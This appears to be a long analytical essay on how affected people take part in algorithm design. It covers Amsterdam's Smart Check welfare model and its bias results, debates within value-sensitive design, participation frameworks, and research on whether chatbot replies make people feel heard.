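The city tested the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The results came in May 2022, two months after the council's advice, and supported the council's fears about discrimination. The model was about 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

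The team also measured its caseworkers' errors, which builders of such systems rarely do. The caseworkers' bias ran in the opposite direction from the model's, as they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the team reweighted its training data, counting some examples more heavily than others. Among cases that merited investigation, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among cases that did not, it did the reverse. Suppose the records cover 100 people in each group, and 40 Western and 60 non-Western cases merited investigation. Multiplying the 40 by 1.25 and the 60 by 0.83 makes each group count as about 50 cases. For the cases that did not merit investigation, the 60 Western cases are multiplied by 0.83 and the 40 non-Western cases by 1.25, which again gives about 50 each. The model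 is then much less likely to treat features that go with nationality as signs of risk.

On the test data, the correction gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share. However, the gap in the false discovery rate grew, and so did the gap between full-time parents and people without children. The city had not looked at parents, and it tried to correct only for nationality. De Zwart warned in a letter that equal treatment of migrants as a whole could hide unequal treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in certain neighbourhoods.

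The city was satisfied with the model. Its internal tests suggested that the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers, and according to the register entry, it treated groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved the project. The council that represented the applicants was the only one of the main bodies consulted that had not approved it.

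### The pilot and its disputed results

The city says the pilot ran from April to August 2023, but Lighthouse Reports says the model began checking applications only in June. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation.

The bias reversed, and the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It was also 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Caseworkers had also tended to wrongly flag these two groups. Lighthouse Reports found no simple explanation for the change.

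The city calls the bias analysis inconclusive, which may be partly because the pilot was small. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men. If it wrongly flagged 22 per cent more women, that would be about 98, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15 per cent of the time. The city therefore could not prove that the model discriminated, but De Koning said it also could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating.

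The two accounts also disagree about how well the model worked. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that it "appeared to perform better" than the old method and produced fewer false positives. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations mostly increased, while the chance of finding an application that merited investigation barely changed.

These claims are hard to reconcile. If the city investigated more people and was right about as often as before, it must have investigated more people needlessly. The city may have compared the pilot with a different period, or counted false positives only after an employee had checked the model's flags, but its published summary doesn't include the figures needed to settle this. Neither side had a good comparison. Pulitzer Center describes a human reviewing the same applications as the model, but Lighthouse Reports says the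 model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, which would leave no parallel results to compare.

Lighthouse Reports' version is better supported. Lighthouse published its code and data, and its numbers came from the city, which ran the journalists' tests on the real records and returned the totals. But the city failed to reproduce some of its earlier results exactly, so small differences in the figures mean little.

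Lighthouse Reports also suggests, plausibly, that the extra investigations happened because the threshold of 0.56 was too low. More than half of the training cases merited investigation, far more than in the ordinary run of applications, so the model probably overestimated everyone's risk. Suppose the true proportions were 50 per cent in training and 7 per cent in practice, and that applications otherwise looked alike. The odds that an applicant who scored 0.56 merited investigation would then be (0.56 / 0.44) × (0.07 / 0.93), or about 0.096, which is a probability of just under 9 per cent. The city could have fixed this by raising the threshold, but that would not have explained the reversed bias.

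The city could have run a safer trial by having the reweighted model score new applications in the background while caseworkers handled them as usual, with consequence-free checks like those it had used on the first version. It could then have compared the model with the caseworkers directly, and the reversed bias might have shown up before any applicant was investigated because of it.

### The decision to stop

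De Zwart formally recommended ending the project in early November 2023. He argued that it unavoidably risked automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown it was useful enough to justify that risk. Some of the team wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council, "I have decided to stop the pilot." He later said it would have been very difficult to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias, and that other parties would have been right to criticise him.

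The city council examined the final evaluation in February 2024 and held a technical session in March at the request of two parties, GroenLinks and D66. On 17 April it agreed with the alderman, and the project ended. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

The Participation Council, the first body to call for Smart Check to end, no longer existed by the final vote. The city council had abolished it on 24 January because an evaluation found that it was not working properly, according to Gemeente Amsterdam's *intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024). The decision does not link the abolition to Smart Check.

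### Did participation work?

In its account on openresearch.amsterdam, the city calls citizen participation "crucial" and points out that the council identified variables that could discriminate, that the team removed them before the pilot, and that the politicians who ended the project shared the council's concerns. The city is right about the variables. The council influenced which features the model used, and applicants were probably better off for it.

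There is little sign that the council's advice ended the project. The city carried on for another 20 months and stopped only when its own pilot gave results that the alderman could not defend. If the pilot had shown no bias and fewer investigations, the city would almost certainly have continued, even though the council's objections about proportion and democratic control would have been just as strong. The council turned out to be right about the danger of discrimination, but it had no power to act on that judgement.

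The events therefore better fit the other reading, that the city turned advice to stop into a list of technical corrections. This reading also matches a wider pattern. *Discussing AI and Ethics with Local Communities* (Fontes and Jansen, 2025) reports that evaluations found participation in Amsterdam was often fragmented and late, and more useful for consulting people or lending legitimacy than for giving them real influence.

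In the city's defence, an appointed council of 15 had no democratic mandate to decide policy for a city with some 35,000 welfare recipients. The caseworkers' process was also biased, and rejecting the model did nothing to improve it. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, called the outcome "a decision to go back to the analog process", with its own biases. The city promised a report on its caseworkers' biases but has postponed it several times. Van der Vliet agreed that the old process discriminated, and said the council had always maintained this.

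These points justify looking for something better than the caseworkers' screening, but they don't justify leaving the council's main argument unresolved. In the spring of 2022, the executive could have answered the letter point by point, then given both documents to the city council and asked it to decide whether to go on. Councillors might have approved the pilot anyway, but they would have known that the people it was supposed to help had asked the city not to run it.

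Even a binding veto would have given the council only part of what it wanted. Van der Vliet and other advocates would have preferred the city to address the amount of paperwork, its distrust of recipients, and benefits that lagged behind the cost of living. IJmker recalled a colleague suggesting that the money could have paid for more staff to talk to people in person. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had never applied.

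In January 2025 the city council created a successor to the Participation Council, with six to twelve members. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) requires the executive to give the new body more practical support, including explanations of policy questions. As before, the executive must consider the body's advice but does not have to follow it. Former members of the Participation Council cannot join. The city wants to give other people a turn, but the rule also excludes everyone who learned from the Participation Council's dealings with Smart Check.

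## A sentencing algorithm as a test: who counts as a stakeholder and whose values prevail

Welfare applicants in Amsterdam had an obvious claim to a say in the system that scored them. In *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work*, Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues (2026) use harder cases to test how value-sensitive design defines a stakeholder. They imagine judges setting sentences with the help of a system that predicts how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Some US courts already use a similar system, COMPAS, and in 2016 ProPublica reported that its errors differed by race.

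A thought experiment can't reveal what real defendants or judges want, and Ajmani and colleagues say that it should never replace interviews. It can show what follows from a definition. Their main argument runs like this:

1. A person is a stakeholder if, and only if, they interact with the system or it affects them.
2. Designers should value a person's perspective if, and only if, that person is a stakeholder.
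3. The system affects the owner of a for-profit prison. If it overestimates the risk of reoffending, courts may imprison more people and the owner will earn more.
4. So the owner is a stakeholder (from 1 and 3).
5. So designers should value the owner's perspective (from 2 and 4).

Ajmani and colleagues find this conclusion absurd, given how much harm and exploitation the pursuit of profit has caused in prisons. They object that the definition gives designers no reason to leave prison owners out of workshops, though they don't expect designers to start inviting them.

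The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. Premise 2 is the weakest, and premise 3 is hard to deny. Premise 1 is broader than Friedman and Hendry's version, which counts only people whom a technology "significantly" implicates. Their version would exclude a taxpayer who pays a few cents towards the system, but not an owner whose income depends on it.

### Hearing an interest and giving it weight

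To "value" a perspective could mean finding out what it is or letting it influence the design. The founders of value-sensitive design ask designers to learn about many perspectives that they clearly would not let influence the design. For example, Friedman and Hendry recommend that security analyses consider malicious roles, such as a trusted employee who becomes a thief. The team studies the thief's aims to thwart them. Friedman and Hendry also expect designers to set some groups aside, provided they give their reasons.

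The threshold formula from the opioid example, *F*/(*F* + *M*), shows how much the difference can matter. Suppose judges, defendants, victims and residents together put the harm from a false alarm (*F*) at 6 and the harm from a missed case (*M*) at 4. The system should then flag defendants whose risk is above 0.6. The prison owner gains from a false alarm, so the owner's *F* might be −4, with *M* still at 4. The owner then does best if the system flags everyone.

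If the designers give the owner's figures a tenth of the weight, the average *F* falls to 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × (−4) = 5, and the threshold falls to 5/9, or about 0.56. Some defendants with a risk between 0.56 and 0.6 could then go to prison for longer because that would make the owner richer. If the designers listen to the owner without giving the owner's figures any weight, the threshold stays at 0.6, but they learn that somebody would profit from lowering it. That is a good reason to stop prison companies from funding or adjusting the system.

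The reply to Ajmani and colleagues is right that designers can hear an interest without giving it weight, but a team that counts objections may give weight to the prison owner's interest by accident. Under the value dams and flows method, for example, five prison-company employees in a survey of 60 people could block a feature that steers low-risk defendants towards probation, because their objections count the same as anyone else's. To prevent this, the team would have to decide beforehand whose objections count, and the definition of a stakeholder doesn't help with that decision.

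Friedman and Hendry concede that their stakeholder concepts do not supply "a principled framework for whom or what to include" or for weighing one interest against another. Ajmani and colleagues similarly defend their premises by arguing that value-sensitive design leaves the choice of key stakeholders to the practitioner. Their second premise overstates what the method's founders ask of designers, but they are right that the method has no rule for excluding the prison owner.

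### The legislator with no stake

Ajmani and colleagues also argue that the definition leaves out people who should count as stakeholders. A legislator will never use the sentencing system and, they suggest, will hardly feel its effects. If the legislator's stake came from the risk that angry voters would remove them from office, a legislator elected for life would have none. The chance of one day being a defendant would give everyone a stake, and would give a corrupt legislator a bigger one than an honest legislator.

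The paper avoids these complications with a hypothetical "divine alien legislator". The people of Earth have legitimately elected this being to make policy for them, but it lives light years away, nothing on Earth can affect it, and it doesn't care what happens here. Premise 1 implies that it is not a stakeholder, and premise 2 implies that designers have no duty to consider its view, even on a matter of public policy.

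This argument depends on the "only if" in premise 2, which practitioners of value-sensitive design don't follow. They often consult people for their knowledge. Friedman and Hendry describe a team that interviewed expert architects to help set the design criteria for deciding whether to put solar panels on the roof of a celebrated building in Finland. Friedman and Hendry also treat a project's sponsors as a separate category and ask teams to record the values sponsors bring. A legislature that commissioned the sentencing system would count as a sponsor.

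The definition of a stakeholder could also be broader. R. Edward Freeman, the management scholar whose 1984 account made the term popular, counted anyone who can affect an organisation's objectives as well as anyone those objectives affect. Value-sensitive design counts only those affected. Including those who can affect the objectives would bring in the alien legislator and every lobbyist with some influence over sentencing.

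A better answer is that the legislator doesn't need a stake. We normally want people who make public decisions to have no personal interest in the outcome, and a judge who owned shares in a prison company would have to withdraw from a sentencing case. The alien's indifference to its own advantage would help qualify it to decide, though we would hope it cared about the people on Earth. Designers therefore need to ask whose interests the system affects and, separately, who has the authority to approve it. In Amsterdam, the system affected the applicants' interests, and the elected city council had the authority to approve it. The city's executive failed both groups by going ahead without properly answering either.

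### Two narrower definitions

Ajmani and colleagues test two alternatives. The first, taken from organisational research, counts only legitimate stakeholders, meaning people to whom those who build or run the system have a moral or contractual obligation. The prison owner is owed only what everyone is owed, such as basic human rights, and has no contract for the system. Designers therefore have no duty to value the owner's perspective, although they may still consider it.

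This gives the verdict they want only because of how they describe the owner. If the prison company had helped pay for the system under a contract, it would be a legitimate stakeholder. The test is meant to exclude financial interests, yet anyone who could afford a contract would qualify as a stakeholder. Dropping the word "contractual" would solve this, but designers would still need a theory of what they morally owe, and to whom.

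The argument for including the alien legislator also has a gap. Ajmani and colleagues conclude that the legislator is a legitimate stakeholder because people elected the legislator, but by their definition, they also need to show that the system's makers owe the legislator something. One could add that makers of public systems have a duty to respect the decisions of elected lawmakers, which is plausible but is a further moral premise.

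The other alternative keeps the original definition but adds a priority rule from critical race theory, a body of scholarship on how laws and institutions sustain racial inequality. It requires designers to put the perspectives of systemically marginalised people first. If a previously convicted person from a racial minority and the prison owner disagree, the previously convicted person's view takes priority.

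| Definition | Prison owner | Alien legislator | Convicted person from a racial minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the system or feels its effects | Included | Left out | Included |
| Freeman's: can affect it or feels its effects | Included | Included | Included |
| Has a moral or contractual claim | Left out, unless there is a contract | Included, if makers owe lawmakers respect | Included, if makers owe defendants fair treatment |
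| Original definition, marginalised people first | Included, with low priority | Left out | Included, with priority |

The ranking works well when marginalised people disagree with the prison owner, but it helps less when they disagree with each other. Suppose a defendant and the victim of the crime are both poor, belong to the same minority and live on the same street. The defendant wants the system to flag fewer people, and the victim wants it to flag more. Both have a claim to priority, so the designers need some other reason to choose between them.

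### What people value and what is right

Designers who consult the right people must still decide what to do with their answers. For example, if 70 per cent of local residents say that defendants with high scores should serve longer sentences, the designers must decide whether that support makes it right to build the system that way.

The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits (2011) objected that value-sensitive design has no method for telling genuine moral values from "mere preferences, wishes, and whims". Jacobs and Huldtgren (2018) quote her and develop the point in *Why value sensitive design needs ethical commitments*. Research can show that people hold a value, but not that they should. Writers on design call inferring one from the other the naturalistic fallacy, though philosophers more often speak of the gap between "is" and "ought". *A Novel Pathway for Integrating Ethics into Digital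 Technology Design* (2026) repeats the objection.

Friedman and Hendry agree that facts alone don't establish values, and add that values depend on people's interests and desires within a culture. But what people desire is also a fact, so it can't establish values on its own either. The team can learn from the residents' answers that people are afraid of crime, and perhaps that the courts have let victims down, but not that longer sentences are just. If the answers came from prejudice against one neighbourhood, a larger majority would make matters worse.

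A Dutch approach related to value-sensitive design includes this distinction in its aims. *What is Design for Values?*, from Delft Design for Values, calls for both social acceptance and moral acceptability, so designers must examine stakeholders' values as well as collect them. The residents' support would count towards acceptance, but the team would still have to argue that the longer sentences were morally acceptable.

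Jacobs and Huldtgren say that designers need an ethical theory to make that argument, and they consider three kinds. A general theory, such as one based on maximising overall welfare, is often too vague to settle a particular design. Reasoning from one case to another avoids grand principles, but some principle must still explain why two cases are alike. The third kind, which they prefer, is a small set of mid-level principles for a particular field. The best-known set, from medical ethics, is respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice.

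Designers then have to specify who must do what, to whom and when under each principle. For the sentencing system, a team might turn "justice" into the rule that no one should get a longer sentence because of where they live or what their parents did. The team would then remove those features from the data, even if most residents wanted to keep them and removing them made the predictions worse. The team would also disregard the prison owner's profits, since none of the four principles makes one person's income a reason to imprison another.

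Jacobs and Huldtgren choose mid-level principles mainly because people with different general theories often agree on them. Such agreement may exist in research ethics, but it is much harder to reach on sentencing. Someone who believes that punishment should fit the crime will object to adding a year for offences the defendant has not committed, while someone who judges punishment by its consequences may accept the extra year if it prevents enough violence. Both can accept "justice" and "avoiding harm" as principles and still disagree about whether judges should see the score.

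Even people who accept the score may disagree about what justice requires. Yu and colleagues found in models of reoffending that narrowing the gap in errors between Black and white defendants can raise the total number of errors. One team could think justice requires the smaller gap, while another could think it requires fewer errors overall. Jacobs and Huldtgren acknowledge that people can rank and balance the same principles in different ways. Their proposal would easily settle the question of the prison owner but leave the designers with much of the disagreement they started with.

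### Can moral values override the rest?

*Value-sensitive design and global digital health* (2020) offers a simpler constraint: moral values override other values, while costs and user satisfaction are only factors to trade off. Applied to sentencing, this rule would let a court choose the cheaper of two equally fair systems, but not choose a less fair system because it saved money or filled a private prison.

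Friedman and Hendry similarly say that the method's focus on ethics and morality, together with the duty to consider indirect stakeholders, nudges designers towards human well-being, dignity and justice. They are right to claim only a nudge, because a team that wanted to please a prison company could follow every step and still resist it.

The founders' own list of values includes "ownership and property", which it defines as a right to possess something, use it, manage it and derive income from it. The prison's owner might say that a system which sends fewer people to prison threatens this value. It seems clear that a right to earn income from a building doesn't include a right to have the state fill it with prisoners, but that conclusion depends on an argument about what property rights cover, which the list doesn't provide.

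### Whose list and whose voice

Christopher Le Dantec, Erika Poole and Susan Wyche (2009) thought such lists could also do harm by making researchers less likely to notice values that participants would name themselves. They drew on three case studies and recommended starting with fieldwork so that the values would emerge from people's lives, according to Kegalle and colleagues.

The sentencing system partly supports their objection. The founders' list of values often at stake in computer systems includes privacy, calmness and courtesy, but not justice or mercy. A defendant might care most about getting a second chance, or about a judge treating them as an individual rather than as one of many similar cases. A team using the list could record the second concern as "freedom from bias" and miss the point, because even a perfectly unbiased score would be based on what similar people had done.

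Friedman and Hendry reply that they never meant the list to be complete. They accept that any list risks favouring the values on it, but they think that having none would force each team to start from nothing and make it easier for engineers to ignore values altogether. They also reject the idea that a team must define its values before it talks to anyone, since a project can begin with any of the three kinds of investigation. This is a good defence of using a list as a reminder. The designers of the sentencing system should interview defendants, victims and judges first, then use the list to look for gaps.

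Alan Borning, one of the method's founders, and Michael Muller (2012) were more worried about the researchers' voice. In reports on value-sensitive design, researchers often write what "we" found without explaining who "we" are, which can make their own moral views look like neutral findings. For the sentencing system, it would matter whether the lead designer had worked as a prosecutor or had a brother in prison. Friedman and Hendry report that many projects now include a statement of the researchers' stance. This lets readers look for bias, but it doesn't give defendants any more influence.

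The same criticism applies to the thought experiment about the prison owner. Ajmani and colleagues write that valuing the owner's perspective would be "inconceivable" and that most people would balk at it. They cite earlier work on exploitation in prisons, but they treat their own reaction as the standard a good definition must meet. Many readers will share that reaction, but someone who thinks a well-run private prison serves the public might not. Formal logic can't settle that disagreement because it is about the premises.

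### Are any values universal?

Designers could avoid relying on their own reactions by finding values that everyone shares. The founders of value-sensitive design have changed their position on whether such values exist. *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes their view in the early 2000s as vaguely permissive. They later held firmly that some values are universal, though cultures express them differently. By 2019, Friedman and Hendry would not give a definitive answer.

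Borning and Muller had argued for something like this retreat. They warned that people who believe in universal values have sometimes appointed themselves the keepers of those values and imposed them on others. They wanted the method to take no position on whether universal values exist and to let each project defend its own position. Jacobs and Huldtgren agree, but they think the question matters less than it seems, because even a value that everyone held would need a justification.

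Perhaps every society values fairness in punishment, but designers of the sentencing system would still have to choose between definitions of fairness. Defining it as fitting the sentence to the crime counts against using the score, while defining it as treating equally dangerous people alike counts in favour. Local knowledge may be more useful here than a list of universal values. Residents of a place where police make many arrests for minor offences could explain why a long arrest record is weak evidence that someone is dangerous.

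### Progress without full agreement

Friedman and Hendry reply more broadly to their critics that moral philosophers will not settle these disputes soon and that engineers will keep building things in the meantime. They therefore aim for "progress, not perfection". The method doesn't prescribe a moral theory, but a project can adopt one. Aimee van Wynsberghe used care ethics, which stresses relationships and responsibilities, to design healthcare robots, and Mary Cummings used just war theory to design a missile system's controls.

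Jacobs and Huldtgren also let designers choose their moral theory, so the two sides agree on that point and differ over whether a team may go without one. This freedom is a problem for both, because a company that wants to sell risk scores could look for a theory that permits them, and a theory chosen that way would justify very little. *Ethics and Values in Design* (2021), a review of the field, similarly finds that several approaches leave designers much discretion over which moral theory to apply.

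When people can't agree on principles, Friedman and Hendry suggest looking for an action they all support for different reasons. In their example, some people want a home energy system to save money and others want it to protect the environment, but both groups can accept one that runs the dishwasher when demand is low. In sentencing, the finance ministry and prison reformers might agree to use scores only to move low-risk defendants from prison to probation, because the ministry wants to save money and the reformers want fewer people locked up.

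This is a practical way to make progress, but agreement alone doesn't make a design just. The prison owner and residents who fear crime could also agree to lower the threshold and imprison more people. That agreement would harm the defendants, so the designers need some limits that no coalition of stakeholders can override.

The designers could combine the two positions by writing down those limits before they consult anyone. They might state that neither profit nor hostility to a group can justify a longer sentence, and explain why. Stakeholders could challenge those reasons and would have real influence over questions the limits leave open, such as how many extra errors to accept for a smaller racial gap. Publishing the limits first would also make it harder for the team to pick a principle later to suit its client.

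The team might also conclude that no one should serve extra time for a crime they are only predicted to commit. Friedman and Hendry accept that a design process can end with a decision not to build or advice to return to an older method, for example by replacing unreliable electronic voting machines with a paper-based system. The team could then advise the court to sentence people without the scores, even if every judge who tried the system had liked it.

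## What counts as meaningful stakeholder voice

Stakeholders have a meaningful voice when they are informed, have enough power to change or stop a design, speak early enough to do so, and get an answer with reasons. Without these conditions, a team can invite all the right people and still give them no influence. City planners argued over these conditions long before anyone applied them to algorithms.

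### Arnstein's ladder and the four modes

Sherry Arnstein had advised the US government on involving residents in Model Cities, a programme to rebuild poor neighbourhoods. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), she ranked eight kinds of participation by how much power residents had:

| Rungs, from the bottom | What happens | Arnstein's label |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation, therapy | Officials use meetings to win residents over, or treat their complaints as a personal failing | Nonparticipation |
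| Informing, consultation, placation | Residents receive information, give opinions, or get a few seats on a board that can outvote them | Tokenism |
| Partnership, delegated power, citizen control | Residents negotiate decisions, make most of them, or run the programme | Citizen power |

The ladder ranks participation by who makes the decisions, regardless of attendance. A planning office that holds forty public meetings but makes every decision itself is still only consulting.

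Arnstein's ladder works less well when stakeholders disagree, because it mostly describes power passing from officials to citizens. WikiProject organisers had real power over Wikipedia's recruitment tool, and they used it in a way that may have kept some newcomers from being invited. Citizen control, the ladder's top rung, is also not always appropriate. If the patients now waiting for a kidney wrote the ranking rule alone, they would be deciding a matter in which they have a personal stake.

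Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, drew on Arnstein and on nine traditions of participation, including value-sensitive design, to describe four modes. Suppose a city wants an algorithm to rank families waiting for social housing:

| Mode | What stakeholders do | In the housing example |
|---|---|---|
| Consult | State preferences | Tenants rank ten factors that officials have chosen |
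| Include | Discuss options that others have defined | Tenants and officials debate three draft formulas |
| Collaborate | Help create the options | Tenants write some of the drafts |
| Own | Shape the process and decide the outcome | A tenants' association decides whether to have a formula at all, and which |

Delgado and colleagues want teams to state in advance how much say people will have, though they don't claim that every project should aim for ownership. They also want teams to answer four questions: why the project needs participation, what is open to discussion, who takes part, and in what form. A project can collaborate on one of these and only consult on another. For example, the food charity let people set the weights in its algorithm, but the researchers chose the factors to be weighed.

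### What 80 projects let people decide

Delgado and colleagues then used the framework to analyse 80 research papers that described participatory work on an AI system, and interviewed 12 of the papers' authors. They coded each question separately, so they give no single percentage of projects for each mode. Their overall finding is that most projects consulted people, and only a handful let them drive any part of the design. The counts show where the limits were:

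| What the project did | Projects, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Involved stakeholders in the user interface | 80 |
| Let project leaders choose the participants | 74 |
| Drew out preferences or values, for example by survey or interview | 68 |
| Met the same participants more than once | 18 |
| Involved stakeholders in order to shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Took their input on the model, features, objective or thresholds | 8 |
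| Found participants through an established relationship with a community | 6 |
| Involved community stakeholders from beginning to end | 3 |
| Let stakeholders rule out AI | 0 |

Most of the value choices in an algorithm concern its objective, data and thresholds, and in nine out of ten projects, the project teams made those choices alone. Stakeholders could comment on how the system explained its output but had no say in what it predicted.

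The zero in the last row is weaker evidence than it appears, because Delgado and colleagues searched for papers about designing AI systems, and a team whose stakeholders persuaded it not to use AI would probably have had no such paper to publish. The other counts are harder to explain this way. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) reports that Corbett and colleagues found a similar pattern when they placed academic AI projects on Arnstein's ladder.

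*Who Is in the Room?* (De Masi, Manzano and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of value-sensitive design in healthcare AI that screened 819 articles and found only nine that engaged with the method meaningfully. This does not mean that the other 810 tried the method and failed, because reviewers discard most of what any search turns up. Most of the nine dealt only with values that concern individuals, such as trust and autonomy, and largely left out equity, justice and the accountability of institutions.

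### A hearing that cannot change the decision

People value being heard even when it has no effect. *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (Lind, Kanfer and Earley, 1990) reports an experiment in which students worked towards a performance goal set by the experimenter. Some students could give their opinion before the goal was set, others only afterwards, when they knew it would not change, and a third group had no say. Students who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, followed by those who spoke afterwards and then those with no say.

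The experiment separates two reasons for wanting a voice. Students who spoke before the goal was set could hope to influence it, which helps explain why they rated the procedure fairer than those who spoke afterwards. But students who spoke afterwards still found the procedure fairer than students who never spoke. Being asked seems to have shown them some respect. A team that expects to refuse a request therefore still has a reason to listen to it. However, the experiment involved students and a small laboratory task, and someone who has lost a home or a benefit may react quite differently to a hearing that can't help.

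If people feel better after speaking, a cynical manager could exploit this result by making the decision first and then holding a listening session to raise ratings. Satisfaction surveys would not expose this, because they measure the feeling the session was meant to produce.

Someone who argues a case before an open-minded committee and loses has still had a fair hearing. Stakeholders have a meaningful voice if an argument could still change the decision when they speak. Participants often can't tell whether this was possible, but dated records can show it. If the city signed the contract for its housing algorithm in March and met the tenants in May, the meeting couldn't have changed the decision to sign, however highly the tenants rated it.

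### Feeling heard by a chatbot

Chatbots make it much easier to make people feel heard. In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) asked people to describe a difficult situation in their lives. Either another participant or Microsoft's Bing Chat wrote a reply. The researchers then told each person, truthfully or not, that the reply came from a human or from an AI. About 455 people rated the replies.

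The table shows differences in average ratings on a seven-point scale. They come from a reanalysis of the posted data in cjleelab's *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, a Korean statistics course page. The last column is the sum of the other two, which is reasonable because the effect of the text did not depend on the label.

| Rating | AI text instead of human text | AI label instead of human label | Labelled AI reply compared with labelled human reply |
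|---|---|---|---|
| I felt heard | +0.57 | −0.68 | −0.11 |
| The reply was accurate | +0.69 | −0.32 | +0.37 |
| The responder understood me | +0.72 | −0.70 | +0.02 |
| I felt connected to the responder | +0.64 | −0.93 | −0.29 |

Wakslak says in USC Marshall's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Can Help People Feel Heard* that the effects of the better text and the unwelcome label on feeling heard "essentially cancel each other out". In the other rows, people would be expected to find the AI's reply more accurate than a human's even when it is honestly labelled, but to feel less connected to whoever wrote it.

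Later studies support both effects. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people, in which an AI wrote every reply. People found the replies more empathic and supportive when they were labeled as human, and less so if they suspected that the human had used AI. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert et al., 2026) reports that the AI had an advantage only when it was labeled as human.

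Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let people choose between human and AI replies that were honestly labelled. In three studies based on imagined situations, people picked the human 57 to 62 per cent of the time, but those who chose the AI felt more heard by its replies. The AI's lead was 0.84 points when undergraduate assistants wrote the human replies, and only 0.21 points when those replies came from a selected set, some by trained crisis responders. So part of the AI's advantage in such research comes from comparing it with people who aren't very good at comforting strangers.

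These studies all concern personal troubles, and nobody in them was asking an institution for anything. A family that disputes its place on the housing list wants someone to check the ranking, and a warm reply doesn't meet that need if it leaves a mistake uncorrected. The city could use a chatbot to send sympathetic letters to 5,000 objectors and improve its ratings without an official reading a single objection. In that setting, people could reasonably rate a reply lower because it was labeled as AI. However well the software understood their complaint, they would have no evidence that anyone with the authority to act had seen it.

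### What companies do

Kallina, Bohné and Singh analysed 56 documents offering guidance to companies from 29 organisations, including UN bodies, governments and campaign groups. Twenty-six of the 29 organisations recommended involving stakeholders to rebalance decision-making power, and 22 recommended it to anticipate risks.

The researchers then surveyed 130 people who work on AI and interviewed ten of them. Most practitioners had commercial reasons for involving others. For example, 58 per cent wanted to understand stakeholders' needs and 48 per cent wanted to make the product easier to use, while 11 per cent wanted to give a say to the people it affected. These motives matter because they determine who gets invited:

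| Group | Practitioners who said the system affected this group | Practitioners who involved it |
|---|---|---|
| General public | 28% | 4% |
| People affected who don't use the system | 32% | 11% |

Kallina and colleagues found no significant evidence that teams were more likely to involve groups they expected to affect. The test could easily have missed a difference, since 4 per cent of 130 is only about five people, but the gaps in the table are large enough to be clear whatever the test found.

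Companies also consult stakeholders late. The most common methods were prototype trials (42 per cent) and usability tests (41 per cent), which normally come after a team has fixed the objective. None of the ten interviewees had developed the objective with intended users or affected non-users. Nearly all said their own or a client's management had set it, and only three used outside views to check whether it was worth pursuing.

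Usability testing is valuable, and customers have some power without any formal process because they can take their money elsewhere. Indirect stakeholders don't have that power. A tenant rejected by a landlord's screening software is not the software company's customer, and the company may sell more if landlords like strict scores. Companies therefore have the least commercial incentive to listen to the people who most need to be invited into the design process.

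The actual situation may be worse. Ninety-nine of the 130 respondents came from Prolific, which pays people to take surveys, and their experience was self-reported. The interviewees had volunteered, and nearly half wanted their management to give broader involvement more priority.

### Unpaid work and cover for a decision

Sloane, Moss and colleagues argue in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020) that practices described as participation can be harmful. They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. People who label images or correct a chatbot's answers help build AI, often for little or nothing in return. If companies call this participation, they can claim to be inclusive while using free labour.

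Paying people would remove part of the injustice but wouldn't give them a voice. A worker who earns a good wage marking posts as "toxic" under a company's definition still has no say in the definition or in what happens to the people who wrote the posts. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes a ledger that links each contribution, including labels, prompts, reports of harm and arguments made in workshops, to changes in a system. The ledger would help people claim pay and credit, but it should list contributions to a system separately from influence over it. Otherwise, a company could report 10,000 labellers as participants.

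The other criticism is that consultation can lend legitimacy to a decision an organisation has already made. *The urban right to AI* (2026) describes how this can happen without anyone lying. Experts define the problem, choose the measures of success and keep control of updates, then invite public feedback. Even if the feedback is sincere and the experts read all of it, the main decisions are no longer open.

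One of Kallina and colleagues' interviewees said management pressed them to "try and get the answers that we want". The interviewee had found serious risks to a vulnerable group, and management was worried about bad publicity.

Once an organisation has held a consultation, it may tell critics who ask for a real say that they have already had one. Participants may also fear the consequences of speaking frankly. *Participatory, not Punitive* (2026), a study in which students recommended rules for AI in their own classroom, used student-led workshops because students may not be candid in front of teachers. It concludes that avoiding tokenism requires early involvement, shared authority and conditions in which people can safely disagree.

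### Cost, expertise and scale

Builders have practical replies to these criticisms, most of them given by Delgado and colleagues' interviewees. The first is that participation takes time. "When I say participatory, I mean two hours," one researcher admitted, adding that this was better than nothing. Academics had to publish quickly and fit projects into a semester, while company researchers had to justify the time against targets set from above. Participants are busy too, and few would want to attend every design meeting.

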